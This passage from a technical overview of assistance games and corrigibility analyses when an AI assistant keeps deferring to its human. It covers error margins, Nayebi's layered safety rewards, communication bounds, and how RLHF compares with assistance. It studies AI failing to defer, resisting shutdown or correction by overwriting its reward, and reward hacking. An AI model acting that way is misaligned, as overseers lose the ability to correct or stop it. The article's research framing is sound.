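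### How much error deference can survive

A theorem's conclusion can still hold when its assumptions are only nearly true. Suppose that deferring to the human is worth $\Delta$ more than acting, and that the assistant's estimate $\hat{Q}$ of each option's value $Q$ is off by less than $\Delta/2$. Then

$$\hat{Q}(\text{defer}) - \hat{Q}(\text{act}) > \left(Q(\text{defer}) - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) - \left(Q(\text{act}) + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) = 0,$$

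so the assistant still defers. The limit can't be any looser, because errors of exactly $\Delta/2$ in opposite directions produce a tie. Errors that raise or lower both estimates equally do no harm.

How useful this is depends on the size of $\Delta$. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu \ge 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, as in the examples of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the human is rational. Waiting then gains exactly the harm that she prevents on average, which is

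$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The table gives the results for $\sigma = 1$.

| Expected value of acting | Chance that acting does harm | $\Delta$ | Largest safe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 | 0.0042 |
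| 3 | 0.13% | 0.00038 | 0.00019 |

An assistant that is fairly sure its action is good therefore needs very accurate estimates to keep deferring. An unreliable human reduces $\Delta$ further. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 1 and −1 and a human who is right 90% of the time, $\Delta$ is $0.9 - p$ once the probability $p$ that the action is good reaches 1/2. It is 0.1 at $p = 0.8$ and negative above 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Any loss from waiting, such as wasted time, also reduces $\Delta$.

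Confidence does not always make $\Delta$ small. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.999 and −500 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.499 and waiting for a reliable human is worth 0.999, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. But an assistant that saves time by ignoring the unlikely case values both options at 1, and it will then act if waiting carries any penalty. Carey's assistant with the sign error makes a much larger mistake, overestimating the average value of the risky path by 52, which no plausible $\Delta$ would offset.

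A developer may know only how much total reward an assistant earns. Suppose that, on average, this is at most $\eta$ less than the best response to its user would earn. Whenever the assistant acts although deferring would be worth at least $\Delta$ more, it loses at least $\Delta$ relative to the best it could still have done. The expected total of these losses is at most $\eta$, so the expected number of such failures is at most $\eta/\Delta$. If the optimum is 100, an assistant that earns 99 could fail to defer ten times, losing 0.1 each time. Unless P = NP, the most a fast algorithm can guarantee, even in one-round assistance games, is 63% of the optimum, which would allow about 370 such failures.

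Near-optimality therefore guarantees a property only if violating that property would lose more reward than near-optimality allows. If one optimal pair of policies withholds information and another does not, a planner can pick either without losing any reward, so near-optimality does not rule out withholding.

A designer can make $\Delta$ larger by rewarding deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate rewards, for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights fall in that order, with gaps large enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure of safety. In a single decision, the probability of acting without permission, switching itself off, lying or causing an avoidable side effect is at most

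$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

The three $\Delta$s are the margins that the weights create. $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the shortfall from the best policy, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total reward. For example, with weights of 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, and a full penalty for any side effect, the margins are 7, 3 and 1. Keeping the probability below 1% then requires $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ to stay below about 0.007.

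This theorem doesn't require an optimal policy, so it directly answers the argument from hardness. However, the bound on the model error has to hold for every possible course of events, and a learned model can be accurate on average yet badly wrong in rare cases. The assistant also asks permission for everything, which lowers its reward in cases like Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example. And Nayebi proves that an assistant can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still do more harm than good.

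### The cost of agreeing on what matters

A separate line of work concerns how much a human and an AI have to tell each other. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states. The agents start with different priors and different private information. They count as agreeing when, with probability above $1 - \delta$, their expectations for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

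The agents in the lower bounds are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so the bounds count only the bits they exchange. In the table, $\nu$ is the distance between the agents' priors, and the bounds leave out constant factors.

| Which ways of communicating | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All | $MN^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs less than half as far apart as they began | $MN^2\,(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
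| Those that first build a common prior by a standard method, with no bit changing any likelihood by more than a fixed factor | $MN^2\,(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a small set. The bound that covers all communication supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For one user, one assistant, a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes. The bound that includes $D$ is a bigger problem. If the state records whether each of 30 files uses a module, there are $2^{30}$ states, and with $\nu = 1/2$ the agents need about 270 megabytes per objective. But this bound applies only to the restricted kind of communication, and to objectives and priors chosen to be difficult.

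When the agents have limited computing power, the paper's upper bounds become enormous. For two such agents with a common prior, one objective and tolerances of 1/2, Nayebi's bound is roughly $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations. This bound is for one protocol, so a better protocol might need far fewer.

Another lower bound, for agents that learn about each other by sampling, grows exponentially with $D$. Nayebi takes it to show that reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its objective, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The proof uses two priors that differ by only about $e^{-D}$, so they give nearly the same expectation for any objective between 0 and 1 before either agent learns anything. The bound describes how hard it is to detect a very rare difference, which matters if the rare state is a catastrophe and the objective gives it enough weight.

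The hardness does not count against assistance in particular. Nayebi applies the same framework to preference-based training, where the messages are raters' judgments. Assistance games even avoid part of the difficulty by assuming a common prior, which Nayebi criticises.

In the comments on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, a reader objects that a language model may already have learned most human values from its training text and would need only a pointer to them. Nayebi replies that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader answers that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about $10^{15}$ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both points are sound, since the bound counts bits and not how hard they are to obtain. If pretraining supplies most of them, a large set of values could be feasible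 in practice.

### What preference-based training gives up

Developers of language models mostly avoid joint planning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to raters' choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. The second stage has one decision maker and a known reward function, so nobody has to find a policy for the user. Nayebi treats this method and its variants, including Constitutional AI, which uses written principles, as the pipelines in use in 2026.

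Using a single learned reward can change how an assistant behaves if its user can answer questions, object or correct a mistake, because the assistant can then learn more about the reward while it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when an agent in an MDP can't learn more about the reward while it acts, it can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average and behave exactly the same.

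Shah and colleagues built their 2020 comparison on this difference. In reward learning, one process works out what the human wants and another acts on the result. In assistance, a single policy does both, so it can consider how its actions affect what it will learn. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie, but the user is at work and can't answer questions. It can make the crust straight away and ask about the filling when she comes home.

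The same is true in our kitchen. A sandwich and a soup both need one unit of bread and one of meat, so a robot waiting for its user can prepare those and leave the tomatoes until she says what she wants. If the robot has to fix its reward function first, with equal evidence for both meals, it makes the wrong one half the time. According to Shah and colleagues, a robot that separates learning the reward from acting on it also can't limit its questions to those whose answers will affect its plans, or learn from what the user does as they work side by side.

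Laidlaw and colleagues criticise deployed chatbots for lacking an incentive to ask questions, which is part of the same weakness. They add that an autocomplete assistant predicts the user's next action when it could complement it instead. But preference-based training doesn't need a model of how people respond to the assistant, which is one of the hardest parts of an assistance game to get right.

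The two approaches partly overlap. Suh and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an assistant on whole conversations with simulated users, which gives the assistant a reason to find out what the user wants. This kind of training also brings back the need for a realistic human model.

Nayebi objects to preference-based training for a different reason, which is that it combines every norm into one number. Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an agent reliably accept correction across a class of problems that have a shutdown action, an action that replaces the reward with a larger constant, and catastrophes that the reward scores as positive. An assistance game also has a single reward, but that reward depends on θ, which an assistant can't change by overwriting a number. The objection would still apply to an assistant whose developers had replaced θ with a learned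 score.

### What proponents and critics claim now

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls uncertainty about human objectives crucial to building systems "of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans". More recent papers he co-authored make narrower claims. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude from their Minecraft results that assistance games are a tractable way to train assistants in complex environments. By "tractable" they mean that a learned planner can find a helpful response to a fixed human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that, before their work, learning to play assistance games with provable optimality was an open problem. The method that has helped real people so far has no guarantee, and the methods that do have one don't cover long interactions.

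*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* is by a researcher who worked with Hadfield-Menell on assistance as an intern in 2017 and has since largely given up on the approach. It argues that assistance models were "too hard to directly apply to large models and complicated settings" and not very fruitful as theory either, and that a much cruder form of learning from preferences had become the default by 2022.

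AssistanceZero is a partial answer to the complaint about difficulty, because it handled a game with $10^{400}$ goals, though that game is much simpler than open-ended conversation. The complaint about theory is harder to settle. The work of Shah and colleagues and the off-switch game identified specific faults in training on a fixed reward, and developers can use those findings without solving an assistance game. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an overview of the research agenda, gives the agenda a similarly modest aim, which is to understand what can go wrong when people take part directly in training a model and to build tools that help the model learn what they want.
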